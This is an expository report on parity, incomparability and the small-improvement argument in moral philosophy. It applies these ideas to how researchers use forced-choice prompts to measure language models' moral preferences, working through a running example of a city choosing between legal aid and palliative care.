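# Parity, incomparability and small improvements in language models' moral comparisons

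## Better, worse, equal, and how a language model's moral choices are tested

Most economists and decision theorists assume that any two options stand in one of three relations: the first is better, the second is better, or they are equally good. Some philosophers think that for certain pairs, often those that serve very different values, neither option is better and yet they are not equally good. One view is that such options can't be compared at all, but the philosopher Ruth Chang proposed that they can be, by a fourth relation called parity.

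The dispute matters for research on language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. To find out what a model values, researchers often make it choose between two options at a time, then check whether its choices fit a ranking. If the choices don't fit, researchers usually conclude that the model is inconsistent, which assumes that the options had a ranking to begin with.

The running example is an invented city that has money for one new service. It can fund legal aid that prevents wrongful evictions (option A) or a palliative-care team that relieves the suffering of seriously ill people (option B). A third option, A+, is the same legal aid with a few more hours of help each week, at the same cost. A+ is clearly better than A, though only slightly. It is much less clear how A+ compares with B.

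### Placing options on one scale

Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, argues that every comparison needs a "covering consideration", the respect in which one thing is better than another. The palliative-care team may be better than legal aid at relieving pain and worse at preventing injustice. For the city, the covering consideration is the overall moral case for funding one service rather than the other, which plainly applies to both. By contrast, if someone asked whether the number four is tastier than a dream, the covering consideration would be tastiness, which applies to neither.

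Once the consideration is fixed, a ranking rests on two assumptions. Completeness is the assumption that of any two options, one is better or they are equally good. Transitivity is a condition on three options: if x is at least as good as y, and y is at least as good as z, then x is at least as good as z. ("At least as good" covers both "better" and "equally good".)

Together, the two assumptions allow every option to have a number, with better options getting higher numbers and equally good options getting the same one. For a finite list, an option's score can be the number of options on the list that it is at least as good as, including itself. If x is at least as good as y, then by transitivity x is also at least as good as everything that y is at least as good as, so x's score cannot be lower than y's. If x is strictly better, its score is higher, because it includes x itself and y's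 score does not. By completeness, every pair of options stands in one of these relations, so the scores agree with all the comparisons. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, use a count of this kind to derive a ranking from a model's choices.

The resulting numbers convey only order, so scores of 3, 2 and 1 could be replaced by 900, 12 and 5. Such a scale is ordinal. A cardinal scale also gives meaning to the distances between its numbers. On a thermometer, for example, the 180 degrees Fahrenheit between the freezing and boiling points of water measure a difference in temperature. In economics, a "utility function" is an assignment of numbers that matches a chooser's preferences. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) describes preferences as "coherent" when they are both complete and transitive.

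The two assumptions can fail separately. A strict cycle, in which x is better than y, y better than z, and z better than x, violates transitivity. No numbers can represent it, because one of them would have to be greater than itself. A city official violates completeness if she judges A+ better than A, but B neither better than, worse than nor equal to either of them. Her judgments contain no cycle or contradiction, but they still fit no single scale, because any number for B would be greater than, less than or equal to the number for A, and she rejects all three comparisons.

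### Incommensurable values and incommensurable options

Two things are incommensurable if they lack a common measure. The idea goes back to the Pythagoreans, who found that the length of the diagonal of a square with sides of length one is not a ratio of whole numbers. The diagonal is still longer than the side, and Chang points out that both lengths have a place on the scale of real numbers. So two things can lack a common measure and still be ranked.

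The same caution applies to values. Two values, such as fairness and pleasure, are incommensurable when no cardinal unit measures both. Options, such as careers, policies or services that a city might fund, each realise one or more values to some degree. Legal aid chiefly serves justice towards tenants, and palliative care chiefly serves the relief of suffering. Even if no unit measured both justice and relief, so that nobody could say how many prevented evictions equal one eased death, the two services could still be ranked. If the legal-aid service would instead prevent several hundred wrongful evictions a year while the palliative team would visit one patient once, most people would rank the legal aid higher without needing an exchange rate.

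This is why pluralism, the view that there are several irreducible basic values, does not by itself make any two options incommensurable. Pluralism makes incommensurable pairs easier to believe in, and philosophers' examples usually involve options that serve different values. But anyone who claims that A and B are incommensurable needs an argument about A and B in particular. The best known is the small-improvement argument, which depends on whether a slight gain, such as the one in A+, would settle the comparison.

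Denying pluralism does not rule out pairs of options that fail to rank. John Stuart Mill thought happiness was the only value but came in different qualities as well as different amounts. If he was right, two options might fail to rank because the happiness they offer differs in quality. Regret is also a poor guide to whether options fail to rank. The philosopher James Griffin observed that a choice can mean losing something irreplaceable even when one option is clearly better. A person or a language model may write movingly about the dying patients whom a legal-aid budget leaves without help, and still have judged legal aid the better use of the money.

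Philosophers use "incommensurable" in conflicting ways. Isaiah Berlin called values incommensurable when people cannot fully realise both together. Griffin used the word for values ranked so firmly that any amount of one outranks any amount of the other. Joseph Raz used "incommensurable" and "incomparable" interchangeably for options, whereas Chang recommends keeping "incommensurable" for values that lack a common unit.

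This report uses these terms much as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* does. Two options are incommensurable when neither is better and they are not equally good, whatever the reason. They are incomparable when no comparative relation holds between them at all. They are on a par when Chang's fourth relation holds between them, which makes them incommensurable but still comparable. "Incommensurable values" is a separate term for values without a common unit.

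### The forced-choice test

In a pairwise forced-choice test, researchers describe two options and tell the model to name one. Wasson and colleagues present two short descriptions of wrongdoing, numbered 1 and 2, ask which is morally worse, and tell the model to reply with only a number. Mazeika and colleagues present two states of the world and ask which the model would prefer. In one task from *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) ask models to choose which of two people a self-driving car should sacrifice. For the city's choice, the prompt would describe legal aid as option 1 and palliative care as option 2, ask which service the city has the stronger moral reason to fund, and allow only "1" or "2" as a reply.

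Which option is better, the subject of the philosophical claim, is a different question from which option a model "prefers", because a model might prefer a state of the world for reasons that have nothing to do with morality. Chawla and colleagues use "preference" to mean only that a language model behaves as if it followed a preference ordering, and they make no claim about its internal workings.

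Language models often favour an option because of its position in the prompt or its label, so researchers present each pair in both orders. Suppose a model selects legal aid 90 per cent of the time when it is listed first and 30 per cent when it is listed second. The average is 60 per cent, and Mazeika and colleagues use averages like this. Averaging stops position from favouring either service overall, but it also hides how strong the effect was, since 60 per cent in each order would give the same figure. Wasson and colleagues analyse the two orders separately before combining them. Chawla and colleagues vary the prompt more, using four wordings for each task and randomly drawn letters as labels.

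The choice probability is the probability that a model selects a given option of a pair. One way to estimate it is to ask the same question repeatedly and count the answers. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word, part of a word, or symbol) and then usually draws one at random, with a temperature setting that controls how random the draw is. Mazeika and colleagues mostly ask each prompt ten times at a temperature of 1. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, run ten trials with the options in each order at a temperature of 0. At that setting a model almost always takes the likeliest token, so repeated trials should reveal less about how its probabilities are spread. Counting also introduces sampling error. With twenty independent draws and a true probability of one half, observed shares of 40 or 60 per cent are common.

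Wasson and colleagues calculate choice probabilities without sampling. They read the probabilities that the model assigns to "1" and "2" as its first token, and divide each by the sum of the two. If "1" has probability 0.54 and "2" has 0.36, the choice probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, and the remaining 0.1 is ignored. On average, the two labels together accounted for at least 98 per cent of the probability in each of the five models tested, so very little was ignored in practice.

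The method records the model's answer before any written reasoning, and Wasson and colleagues acknowledge that models that reason in writing first can reach different conclusions. It also cannot test models whose developers do not disclose token probabilities, such as Anthropic's Claude. Ajayi and colleagues count replies instead, so they can test models both with and without reasoning.

### What the test leaves out

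These tests produce a single number for each pair, such as how often the model chose legal aid over palliative care, but this doesn't show why the model chose it. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) object in *Mind the Gap* that a choice between two answers merges preference strength, indifference and uncertainty into one outcome. The tests also don't offer the answer "neither is better".

If the city required four human advisers each to name one of the two services, over and over, how often an adviser named each service would not show how she compared them. The first adviser thinks the services are equally good and tosses a coin. The second thinks that neither is better and that they are not equal either, so she has to pick, which means selecting one without judging it better. The third believes that one service is better but cannot tell which, so she guesses. The fourth thinks legal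 aid is slightly better but often misreads the question. All four could select legal aid about half the time. The second adviser might also name legal aid every time out of habit, and her record would then look like a firm judgment in its favour.

This creates a problem for measuring completeness. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that an agent might leave some pairs undecided, and they call these missing comparisons "preferential gaps". But their proxy for completeness is how confidently and consistently a model chooses. A model can choose consistently between two options and still have a gap there, because the format requires it to pick one. When a model always gives the same letter, whichever option it stands for, they interpret this as expressing indifference and, after averaging over both orders, count it as a 50–50 preference. That may be right for some pairs, but a model that treated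 two options as incommensurable could also give the same letter every time, and the average would be the same.

Studies seldom analyse replies other than the two permitted answers. Chawla and colleagues discard any output that does not name one of the two labels, and they drop the verdict that neither joke is funnier from the human joke ratings they use for comparison. Wasson and colleagues report that one model, Gemini, gave some probability to words such as "Both" and "Neither", though never more than 0.074 per cent. That figure is weak evidence about the model's moral judgment, because the prompt asked for only a number. A model that follows instructions would give those words almost no probability, even if it would use them when free to answer.

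Some tests offer more answers. Mahajan and colleagues add "Equal Preference" and "Depends", and *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) includes a coin flip as an option in its moral choices. These are improvements, but none corresponds exactly to incommensurability. "Equal Preference" most naturally expresses a tie. "Depends" suggests that more detail would decide the case. A coin flip is a sensible response both to a tie and to options that have no ranking.

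The omission matters most when a model's choices fit no single scale. Mazeika and colleagues treat some misfit as random variation around one underlying score for each option. Wasson and colleagues regard a cycle of moral judgments as irrational because no assignment of degrees of wrongness could produce it. Ajayi and colleagues hold that a model that prefers one option to another should, except in unusual cases, also prefer an improved version of the first option to the second, and they count failures to do so as incoherence. Chawla and colleagues propose that a model's choices may mix several internally consistent orderings, but each ordering is still complete.

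If A and B have a definite ranking, selections that fit no single scale have to be explained by mistakes, noise or the influence of the prompt. This applies to the city populations that Chawla and colleagues also had their models compare, since their true order is on record. If A and B are incommensurable, the model may merely be picking when it selects A, and then its selection is no evidence that it judged A to be better. Position effects and careless answers are still possible with incommensurable options, so incommensurability cannot explain every irregular pattern. The question is which patterns in a model's moral selections are errors and which are fair responses to options that have no single ranking.

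## The small-improvement argument

Suppose a city official has studied the two services carefully and thinks that neither is the better use of the money. The obvious explanation is that they are equally good. The small-improvement argument is meant to exclude that explanation, and it starts from three judgments:

1. Neither legal aid (A) nor palliative care (B) is better than the other.
2. Legal aid with a few more hours of help each week (A+) is better than A.
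3. A+ is not better than B.

If A and B were equally good, anything better than A would also be better than B. A+ is better than A, so it would be better than B, which contradicts the judgment that A+ is not better than B. So A and B are not equally good. Since neither is better, they are incommensurable.

The step from "better than A" to "better than B" follows from the transitivity of "at least as good as". If A and B were equally good, A+ would be at least as good as A, and A at least as good as B, so A+ would be at least as good as B. B could not also be at least as good as A+, because then A, being at least as good as B, would be at least as good as A+, which contradicts the assumption that A+ is better than A.

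Early versions of the argument concerned preferences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the statistician Leonard Savage hinted at the idea in 1954, and R. Duncan Luce published a version in 1958 that he credited to Howard Raiffa. In a 1974 case quoted in *The argument from small improvement is a red herring* (2023), the philosopher Ronald de Sousa describes a woman who has no preference between her virtue and $1,000. He raises the sum to $1,500 to try to give her a clear preference. She prefers $1,500 to $1,000 but still has no preference between $1,500 and her virtue. De Sousa concluded that the alternatives were incomparable.

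Joseph Raz applied the argument in 1986 to a choice between careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong used it to compare the strength of moral requirements, and these comparisons resemble the moral choices that researchers give language models. Chang (2002) named the argument in *The Possibility of Parity*. In her example, neither a career as a corporate lawyer nor a career as a philosopher is better than the other, and raising the lawyer's salary by $1,000 does not make the legal career better.

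The small improvement must make the option better in the respect being compared. Critics suggested to Chang that $1,000 might make the legal career better as a legal career without making it better as a career. She replied that the same pattern appears between a career in public-interest law and one in corporate law, which can both be judged as legal careers. This objection is less of a problem for the city example, because A+ prevents more injustice than A for the same money.

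### Why the judgments look intransitive

De Sousa observed that the woman's preferences seem inconsistent. If having no preference means indifference, then she values her virtue equally with $1,000 and with $1,500, yet she prefers $1,500 to $1,000. The official's judgments have the same form. If "neither is better" means "equally good", then B is equal to both A and A+, yet A+ is better than A.

The problem comes from treating "neither is better" as a tie. Unlike equality, "neither is better" need not carry over from one pair to the next. For example, a woman's unrelated neighbour is neither an ancestor nor a descendant of the woman's mother or maternal grandmother, yet the grandmother is the mother's ancestor. This doesn't make ancestry intransitive.

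The official's judgments are also consistent with "at least as good as" being transitive, so they violate only completeness. Transitivity can fail only when one option is at least as good as a second and the second is at least as good as a third. Apart from each option being at least as good as itself, the relation holds here only between A+ and A, because B is not at least as good as either version of legal aid and neither version is at least as good as B.

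That diagnosis assumes that transitivity is the principle worth keeping. *The argument from small improvement is a red herring* points out that the same three judgments can be used to argue against transitivity if we assume completeness instead. Since neither A nor B is better, completeness implies that they are equally good. If transitivity held, A+ would be better than B because it is better than A. But A+ is not better than B, so transitivity fails. The three judgments, completeness and transitivity cannot all be true, and the judgments alone do not determine which to reject.

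The argument is therefore weaker than its usual presentation suggests, because anyone who uses it against completeness needs separate reasons to trust transitivity. The standard reason is money pumps, sequences of trades that leave a person with intransitive preferences worse off, though philosophers dispute them. But if we keep completeness and give up transitivity, A and B can be equally good while A+ is better than only one of them, so "equally good" no longer means that either option can replace the other in comparisons. Some philosophers accept this because they think an option's value depends on what it is compared with. If each service has a value of its own, however, it is hard to see what equality would mean.

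### The objection from ignorance

The official may also be wrong to think that neither service is better, since one may be better even if she can't tell which. A rusty balance may stay level when someone adds a coin to one pan, but that doesn't show that the two loads can't be ranked by weight. Donald Regan and Christopher Gowans raised this kind of objection. Regan held that a fully rational person would never be justified in making the three judgments together and should conclude only that she is uncertain how the options compare.

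Chang replies with a case in which nothing seems left to find out. Someone tastes a sharp coffee and a fragrant jasmine tea, and neither tastes better to her. A slightly more fragrant tea would taste better to her than the original, but not better than the coffee. Her own judgment normally settles what tastes better to her, so it is odd to say that one drink does taste better to her but she can't know it. The philosopher Jeff McMahan suggested that her memory of the coffee might fade while she drinks the tea. To avoid that problem, Chang offers a choice between two dresses that a person can see side by side.

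Moral comparisons are different, because the official's opinion doesn't make one service better. For cases without this kind of personal authority, Chang imagines a philosophy department's committee comparing how much talent two candidates, Aye and Bea, have shown in their writing. The members read the candidates' work, argue about it, collect opinions from around the world and conclude that neither has shown more talent. Chang argues that they have positive evidence for this conclusion, and not just a lack of evidence that one candidate is ahead. Anyone who says they are mistaken must explain why careful people make the same mistake so regularly.

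This is a fair demand, but critics can answer that people who search thoroughly for a winner and find none may infer that there is none. Chang rejects this explanation because the committee seems to her to have positive evidence that neither candidate is better. Yet it is unclear how the committee could tell such evidence from evidence that any difference is too small or too hard to detect. The example makes the official's judgment reasonable but doesn't prove that it is true.

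Chang also has an abstract version of the argument that does not rely on anyone's verdict about a particular pair. In the city's case, a legal-aid service offering one hour of help a week is clearly worse than the palliative-care team, but with enough hours it would clearly be better. Assume that one extra hour can't take legal aid from worse than palliative care to better. Then at some number of hours in between, legal aid must be neither better nor worse. Suppose that number is 200 and the two services are then equally good. Legal aid with 200 and a half hours would be better than palliative care, and legal aid with 199 and a half would be worse. But those two versions differ by only one hour, which contradicts the assumption, so the services are not equally good at 200 hours either.

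The argument now depends entirely on the assumption about a single hour. An opponent can say that there is an exact point of equality, though nobody could ever find it, and that a change of less than an hour is enough to cross it.

### The objection from vagueness

The abstract version resembles the sorites paradox, a puzzle about vague words. Removing one grain from a heap of sand never seems to stop it being a heap, but repeating that step leads to the absurd conclusion that a single grain is a heap. Chang points out that her assumption is weaker, because it says only that one small addition can't take an option from worse to better, which a series of additions still could. But she acknowledges that the argument might seem sound only because "better" is vague.

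A vague word such as "bald" has borderline cases. Some men are clearly bald and some clearly are not, but for others even an exact hair count would not settle whether they are bald. Elson's *Incommensurability as Vagueness* describes two leading theories of why this happens. On one, there is no determinate fact about whether a borderline man is bald. On the other, known as epistemicism, there is a fact, but nobody can know it.

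Epistemicism makes the objection from ignorance much harder to answer. If epistemicism is true, and the choice between legal aid and palliative care is a borderline case of "better", then either one service is better or the two are exactly equal. The official's ignorance would not come from missing information, so further research would not help her. Chang's hiring committee could have read every relevant page and still be ignorant in this way.

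Many people find epistemicism incredible because it implies that legal aid becomes the better option at an exact but unknowable number of minutes of advice. But believers in incommensurability face a similar question about when "neither is better" gives way to "legal aid is better" as the hours of legal aid increase. If they say the point is exact but unknowable, they accept the same kind of hidden boundary. If they say the boundary is vague, they need to explain how vagueness and incommensurability fit together.

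On the theory that borderline cases have no determinate answer, the argument fails for a different reason. Elson traces much of the vagueness in comparisons to the lack of an exact exchange rate between the qualities that matter. Suppose, with invented figures, that A prevents 90 wrongful evictions a year, A+ prevents 92, and B eases 30 deaths. Easing one death might count for as much as preventing anywhere from two to four evictions, with no fact about which rate is correct. B is equivalent to preventing 60 evictions at a rate of two, which makes both versions of legal aid better, and 120 at a rate of four, which makes B better than either. A+ is better than A at every rate.

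It is then indeterminate whether A+ is better than B. The official's judgment that it is not better is neither true nor false, so one premise of the small-improvement argument is not true. At every exact rate, one service is better or they are equal, so completeness holds, although it is indeterminate which of the three relations obtains. On this view A and B are not incommensurable, because incommensurability requires that all three relations be false of them.

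Espinoza (2008), in *The small improvement argument*, objects that the argument fails to distinguish incomparability from this kind of indeterminacy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Johan Gustafsson among several others who think that the argument does not rule out indeterminacy. The argument is not refuted just because "better" might be vague, since a premise can be true even if we can imagine it being indeterminate. The objection becomes serious when there is reason to think that a particular comparison is a borderline case. There often is such a reason in moral choices like the city's, because it is hard to believe that justice and the relief of suffering trade off at an exact rate.

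John Broome made the stronger claim that vagueness and incommensurability cannot coexist. His argument depends on what he calls the collapsing principle. Under this principle, for any comparison of the form "more F than", if it is false that y is more F than x, and not false that x is more F than y, then it is true that x is more F than y.

Suppose we again add hours to legal aid, and there is a range in which legal aid and palliative care are incommensurable, with a vague upper edge. At that edge, it is false that palliative care is better, but not false that legal aid is better. By the collapsing principle, it is then true that legal aid is better, so the case is not borderline. The same reasoning applies to every supposed borderline case at the edge, so the boundary must be sharp. Broome thinks it implausible that "better" has no vagueness here, so he concludes that there is no range of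 incommensurability.

The best-known counterexample to the principle comes from Erik Carlson. Alf and Beth are equal in everything that definitely makes someone a good philosopher, but Alf has more rhetorical skill, and it is indeterminate whether rhetorical skill counts. So it is false that Beth is the better philosopher, but not false that Alf is. The collapsing principle then implies that Alf is definitely better, which seems wrong. Elson regards such counterexamples as decisive. Gustafsson (2018), in *Does the Collapsing Principle Rule Out Borderline Cases?*, defends the principle against the charge that it leads to contradictions when there are borderline cases, but still finds it implausible.

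The collapsing principle still has defenders. *Propping Up the Collapsing Principle* (2015) answers several objections, then concludes that the debate is heading for stalemate unless someone finds a better positive argument for it. Herlitz and Andersson (2018), in *A more plausible collapsing principle*, propose a weaker version to avoid the most common type of counterexample.

Elson shows that the vagueness objection does not need Broome's principle. He argues that people already accept that evaluative words are vague, and that vagueness can explain most of what seems puzzling about hard comparisons, so anyone who adds a further kind of relation, or a failure of all relations, must give a reason for it. Chang responds that hard cases and borderline cases differ in how a person is permitted to deal with them. But the small-improvement argument does not establish that difference by itself,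 and Espinoza's objection succeeds on this point.

### The case for full comparability

Some philosophers argue that no two options could be incommensurable. In *The Case for Comparability* (2020), Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl defend this view for all comparative expressions in natural language, from "taller" to "better". They claim that if two things can each be compared with themselves in how F they are, then one is at least as F as the other. They argue that this principle is needed to explain why certain everyday inferences seem obviously valid, and that exceptions to it would have absurd consequences.

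One set of their arguments uses a seemingly obvious principle they call Strong Monotonicity, which says that anything good is better than anything that isn't good. Suppose that some standard for a "good" service falls between the two versions of legal aid, so that A+ is good and A is not. Palliative care is either good or not good. If it is good, then it is better than A, contrary to the official's first judgment. If it is not good, then A+ is better than it, contrary to her third. To keep all her judgments, the official must deny either Strong Monotonicity or that a standard could fall between A and A+.

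*In defense of value incomparability* (Risberg and Carlsson 2024) replies to these arguments and defends the possibility of incomparable options. Someone who already accepts such options may well doubt the principle. A+ might count as good because of how well it serves justice, and it is not obvious why counting as good on that basis should make it better than a service with different merits. In a companion paper, Dorr and colleagues assume full comparability and draw controversial conclusions about preference, credence and choice. They acknowledge that opponents may treat those conclusions as further reasons to reject comparability. Neither side can therefore win simply by pointing to the unwelcome implications of the other's view.

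Even if Dorr and colleagues are right about full comparability, people may be unable to say which service is better, either because they don't know or because the comparison itself is vague. If they are right, the official's three judgments cannot all be true, but she might still reasonably decline to rank legal aid against palliative care.

The philosopher Andreou examines a "huge-improvement argument" for incomparability, which replaces the small improvement with a large one. If doubling the hours of legal aid still did not make it better than palliative care, the explanation could hardly be that the two were nearly equal. Andreou finds that there seems to be a way around this argument too. She suggests that if incomparability exists, it arises because at least one of the options resists classification as positive, negative or fairly neutral overall. An option that combines a great benefit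 with a grave wrong might be an example. Legal aid and palliative care are both plainly good, so Andreou's suggestion would count against calling them incomparable, however hard they are to rank.

### Experiments with ordinary people

Philosophers mostly defend the three judgments by describing a case and inviting readers to agree. Messerli and Reuter (2016), in *Hard cases of comparison*, gave such cases to people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Participants considered either a hard pair of very different options or an easy pair of similar ones. They compared the two options, compared them again after a small improvement to one, and then compared the improved option with its original version. Each time they could judge one option better, worse, or neither better nor worse than the other.

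In the first study, 99 people compared careers as a lawyer and as an artist, and 97 compared careers at two law firms. The small improvement was two extra holidays. Among those who had said that neither law firm was better, 84.7 per cent preferred the firm with the extra holidays. Among the 42 who had said that neither law nor art was better, only 21.4 per cent preferred the legal career with the extra holidays, and the other 33 still said that neither was better.

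The second study compared a hard choice, between going out with friends and doing sports once a week, with an easy one, between two fitness clubs. The improvement was one dollar. The extra dollar settled the choice for 77.4 per cent of those who had been undecided between the clubs. In the hard case, 60 per cent of the undecided remained so. A small improvement usually breaks a tie between similar options, but these results suggest that it often doesn't when the options are very different.

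In the final comparison, 20 of the 33 people who had twice declined to rank law and art said that the legal career with more holidays was better than the same career without them. Messerli and Reuter report that this proportion, 60.6 per cent, was not significantly above chance, but that the 70.8 per cent in the second study was. Among everyone who saw the hard choices, including those who had a preference from the start, only about one in five made all three judgments in the first study, and about one in six in the second.

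People who don't regard the improved option as better than the original reject a premise of the argument. Messerli and Reuter suggest that some found the improvement too small to bother with, while others were inattentive or wanted to keep their answers consistent. If two extra holidays made no difference to someone, their failure to decide between law and art is not evidence against a tie. An experiment on small improvements therefore has to check that each chooser ranks the improved option above the original.

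Messerli and Reuter say that people who make all three judgments violate transitivity, by which they mean "negative transitivity", the principle that if x is not better than y, and y is not better than z, then x is not better than z. Every complete and transitive ranking satisfies this principle, but an incomplete ranking can violate it even when "at least as good as" is transitive. The experiments therefore show that the participants were irrational only if the options had a complete ranking.

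The results do not rule out ignorance either. Messerli and Reuter argue that if people were undecided only because the options were too close in value to tell apart, most would not have remained undecided after the improvement. This argument counts against an inability to detect only very small differences, but someone who is highly uncertain how friends compare with sport will still be uncertain after a dollar is added to one option. The questions also concerned participants' own lives, so the results are only indirect evidence about moral comparisons.

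In a third study, Messerli and Reuter tested whether people regard hard options as incomparable. Of 155 participants, 71 said that a career as a lawyer was neither better nor worse than one as an architect. These 71 then said how many extra days of holiday would persuade them to choose one of the careers (about nine on average) and rated how important holidays were to them. Messerli and Reuter reasoned that if the careers were incomparable, people would be choosing for the sake of the holidays alone, so those who valued holidays more would need fewer. They found almost no correlation between the importance of holidays and the number of days needed (−0.07), and took this as support for the view that the careers were roughly comparable. But people who value holidays more should need fewer of them on either view, since each day adds more to the improved career. The lack of correlation may reflect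 how people rate the importance of holidays more than whether the careers are comparable.

### From incommensurable to incomparable

If the official's three judgments are true and "at least as good as" is transitive, then legal aid and palliative care are incommensurable. De Sousa and Raz took such options to be incomparable, which requires the further assumption that two things are comparable only if one is better or they are equally good. Chang calls this assumption the Trichotomy Thesis and rejects it. Her "chaining argument", which moves by small changes from an easy comparison to a hard one, is meant to show that some incommensurable options are still comparable. The small-improvement argument is equally compatible with parity and incomparability.

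The argument also leaves open how common incommensurable options are. One convincing case would refute completeness, but it would not show that any other pair of moral options was incommensurable. Nor does it show how large an improvement must be to make one option better than the other. A few more hours of legal aid might not be enough, even if several hundred more would be.

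## Incomparability, parity and permissible orderings

If the small-improvement argument succeeds, the city official knows only that neither legal aid nor palliative care is better and that they are not equally good. Philosophers disagree about what relation, if any, does hold between them. Joseph Raz thought that no comparison holds between such options, while Ruth Chang thinks that they are on a par. Wlodek Rabinowicz, a philosopher at Lund University, asks instead which preferences a reasonable person may have between the options.

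### Raz's incomparability

Raz treats insensitivity to a small improvement as the sign that two options are incomparable, and calls it "the mark of incommensurability" (quoted in Rabinowicz 2009, *Incommensurability and Vagueness*). He does not think that every incomparable pair has this feature. Two options might be neither better, worse nor equally good even though anything better than one is also better than the other. So if a few extra hours of legal aid do settle the official's choice, it doesn't follow that the two services were equally good before.

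Boot (2008), in *Parity, incomparability and rationally justified choice*, explains that on Raz's view reason still determines which incomparable options are "rationally eligible". The will then chooses among them. Both services are eligible because neither is worse than the other, so the official can justify funding either one. If the services were equally good, her choice would make no difference to anything relevant, but if they are incomparable, it may matter a great deal to tenants and patients, although no overall reason favours either group.

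Raz allowed that a large amount of one good can be better than a given amount of another, even if a smaller amount of the first is incomparable with that amount of the second. So on his view, some legal-aid services can be comparable with some palliative-care teams. In Donald Regan's example, which Boot quotes, a great success in one kind of life may be better than a moderate success in another, even though moderate successes in the two kinds are incomparable.

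In *Hard Choices*, Chang (2017) criticises the role Raz gives to the will. In Raz's example, someone chooses between a pear and a banana, which are incomparable, and wants the pear. Raz denies that wanting the pear counts as a reason when she compares the fruit, but he thinks it can make taking the pear rational once the comparison has failed. Chang replies that if the want was relevant from the start, Raz counts it twice, and if it was not, bringing it in replaces the original choice with a new one in which the pear is better.

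This is a good reply to anyone who says that the official's wish to fund legal aid gives her most reason to fund it. Raz could make the weaker claim that it isn't irrational for her to choose an option that is no worse than the other. Chang rejects that too, because incomparable options are "not worse" than each other only because no comparison holds between them, and she doubts that a missing comparison can make a choice rational.

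### Chang's fourth relation

Raz's conclusion depends on the Trichotomy Thesis, which allows only three relations between comparable things. Chang asks us to imagine someone who recognises only "better" and "worse" and calls every other pair incomparable. That person has overlooked equality, and people who recognise only three relations may have overlooked a fourth in the same way.

Chang needs an account of comparability that doesn't begin with a list of relations, so that this doesn't become a dispute about the word "comparable". She distinguishes positive relations, such as "much worse than", which describe how two things are related, from negative ones, such as "not better than", which describe only how they are not related. Two things are comparable if some positive relation holds between them. She also explains comparability through differences in value. Equally good options have a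 difference of zero, while incomparable options have no difference, not even zero.

*Hard Choices* bases its account of parity on whether a difference in value favours one of the options and whether the size of the difference is zero.

| Relation | Does the difference favour one option? | Is its size greater than zero? |
|---|---|---|
| Better or worse | Yes | Yes |
| Equally good | No | No |
| On a par | No | Yes |

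A difference that has a size but favours neither item is hard to understand. Chang explains it by saying that values have qualities as well as quantities. A lemon sorbet and a slice of apple pie give very different kinds of pleasure, but a normal portion of each is "in the same neighbourhood" of pleasure overall. She thinks these two features together are enough for parity. A thimbleful of sorbet would be in a lower neighbourhood than the pie, and so would be worse.

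Parity also has different logical properties from equality. An item is always as good as itself but never on a par with itself. Parity need not be transitive, since A+ may be on a par with B, and B with A, even though A+ is better than A.

Carlson (2007), in *Parity Defined in Terms of Betterness*, finds the idea of a difference that favours neither option obscure. Chang had earlier compared it to the distance between London and Glasgow, which is 345 miles by air but favours neither city. But distance belongs to the pair of cities, whereas a difference in value is supposed to depend on how good each option is. Chang could answer that options on a par differ in the quality of their value and have no ranking by quantity. Carlson thinks this sounds more like incomparability.

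Saying that two services are in the same neighbourhood of moral value has a similar weakness, because it assumes that they can be compared, which Raz would deny. Chang therefore needs a separate argument that some incommensurable options are comparable.

### From Talentlessi to Michelangelo

In her chaining argument, Chang supposes that neither Mozart nor Michelangelo was more creative than the other and that they were not equally creative. She then invents Talentlessi, a very bad sculptor. Mozart was plainly more creative than Talentlessi, so the two are comparable.

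Now suppose a series of sculptors runs from Talentlessi to Michelangelo, each exactly like the one before except for a small gain in one respect that matters to creativity. Chang's "Small Unidimensional Difference Principle" says that if two very different things are comparable, a small change to one of them in a single respect cannot make them incomparable. Mozart is comparable with Talentlessi, so he is comparable with the next sculptor, and so on up to Michelangelo. Since neither Mozart nor Michelangelo is more creative than the other and they are not equally creative, a fourth relation must hold between them.

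The argument does not assume that comparability is transitive. If it did, it would follow in one step that Mozart is comparable with Michelangelo, since each is comparable with Talentlessi. Believers in incomparability would reject that step. They may, for example, think that A+ is comparable with A, and A with some dreadful palliative-care service, without thinking that every service is comparable with every other.

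Chang defends the principle by asking how a slight change could have such a large effect. If there is a difference in value between a career in hang gliding and one in corporate law, how could slightly changing one career remove that difference entirely, without leaving even a difference of zero?

Chang accepts that the principle sometimes fails. Suppose that nobody can weigh one person's well-being against another's, so that one state of affairs is better than another only if someone gains and nobody loses. Two people have well-being levels of 10 and 9 in the first state, and 9 and 10 in the second. The states are incomparable, because each person does better in a different one. But if the first person's level in the second state rises from 9 to 10, the second state becomes better than the first. This small change in one respect makes the states comparable, and reversing it would make them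 incomparable again. Chang therefore limits the principle to cases where the relevant respects can be balanced against one another.

This limit matters for moral comparisons because someone who thinks that no gain in the relief of suffering can be balanced against an injustice has no reason to accept the principle for legal aid and palliative care. Chang says that we have to examine case by case whether the argument applies.

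Small changes can also add up to a new kind of value. Chang imagines a legal career whose salary rises step by step from $82,000 to $515,600. Somewhere along the way the lawyer joins the upper class, which may itself affect how good the career is. If so, the careers at the two ends of the series don't have the same kinds of value. Chang answers that a series can sometimes avoid this, for instance by giving the earlier careers a little of the new value too. In any case, she needs only one pair for which the chain works.

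### The charge that the chain is a sorites

The chain has the same form as the sorites paradox about heaps of sand. Chang points out that sound arguments can have this form too. For example, zero is a natural number, and adding one to a natural number gives another, so every number in the series is a natural number. The question is whether her principle seems true only because "comparable" is vague.

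She gives two reasons to think not. "Comparable" doesn't seem to come in degrees as "bald" does, though she admits this may not be decisive. She also argues that hard comparisons are not borderline cases. Suppose Jack has to sort people into "bald" and "not bald", and he knows everything about Herbert's hair. Herbert is a borderline case, so Jack may flip a coin. If Jill puts Herbert in the other group, they don't really disagree. But suppose they have to say whether keeping a certain promise is morally better than bringing about great happiness. If Jack says yes and Jill says no, they do disagree, and flipping a coin can't settle who is right.

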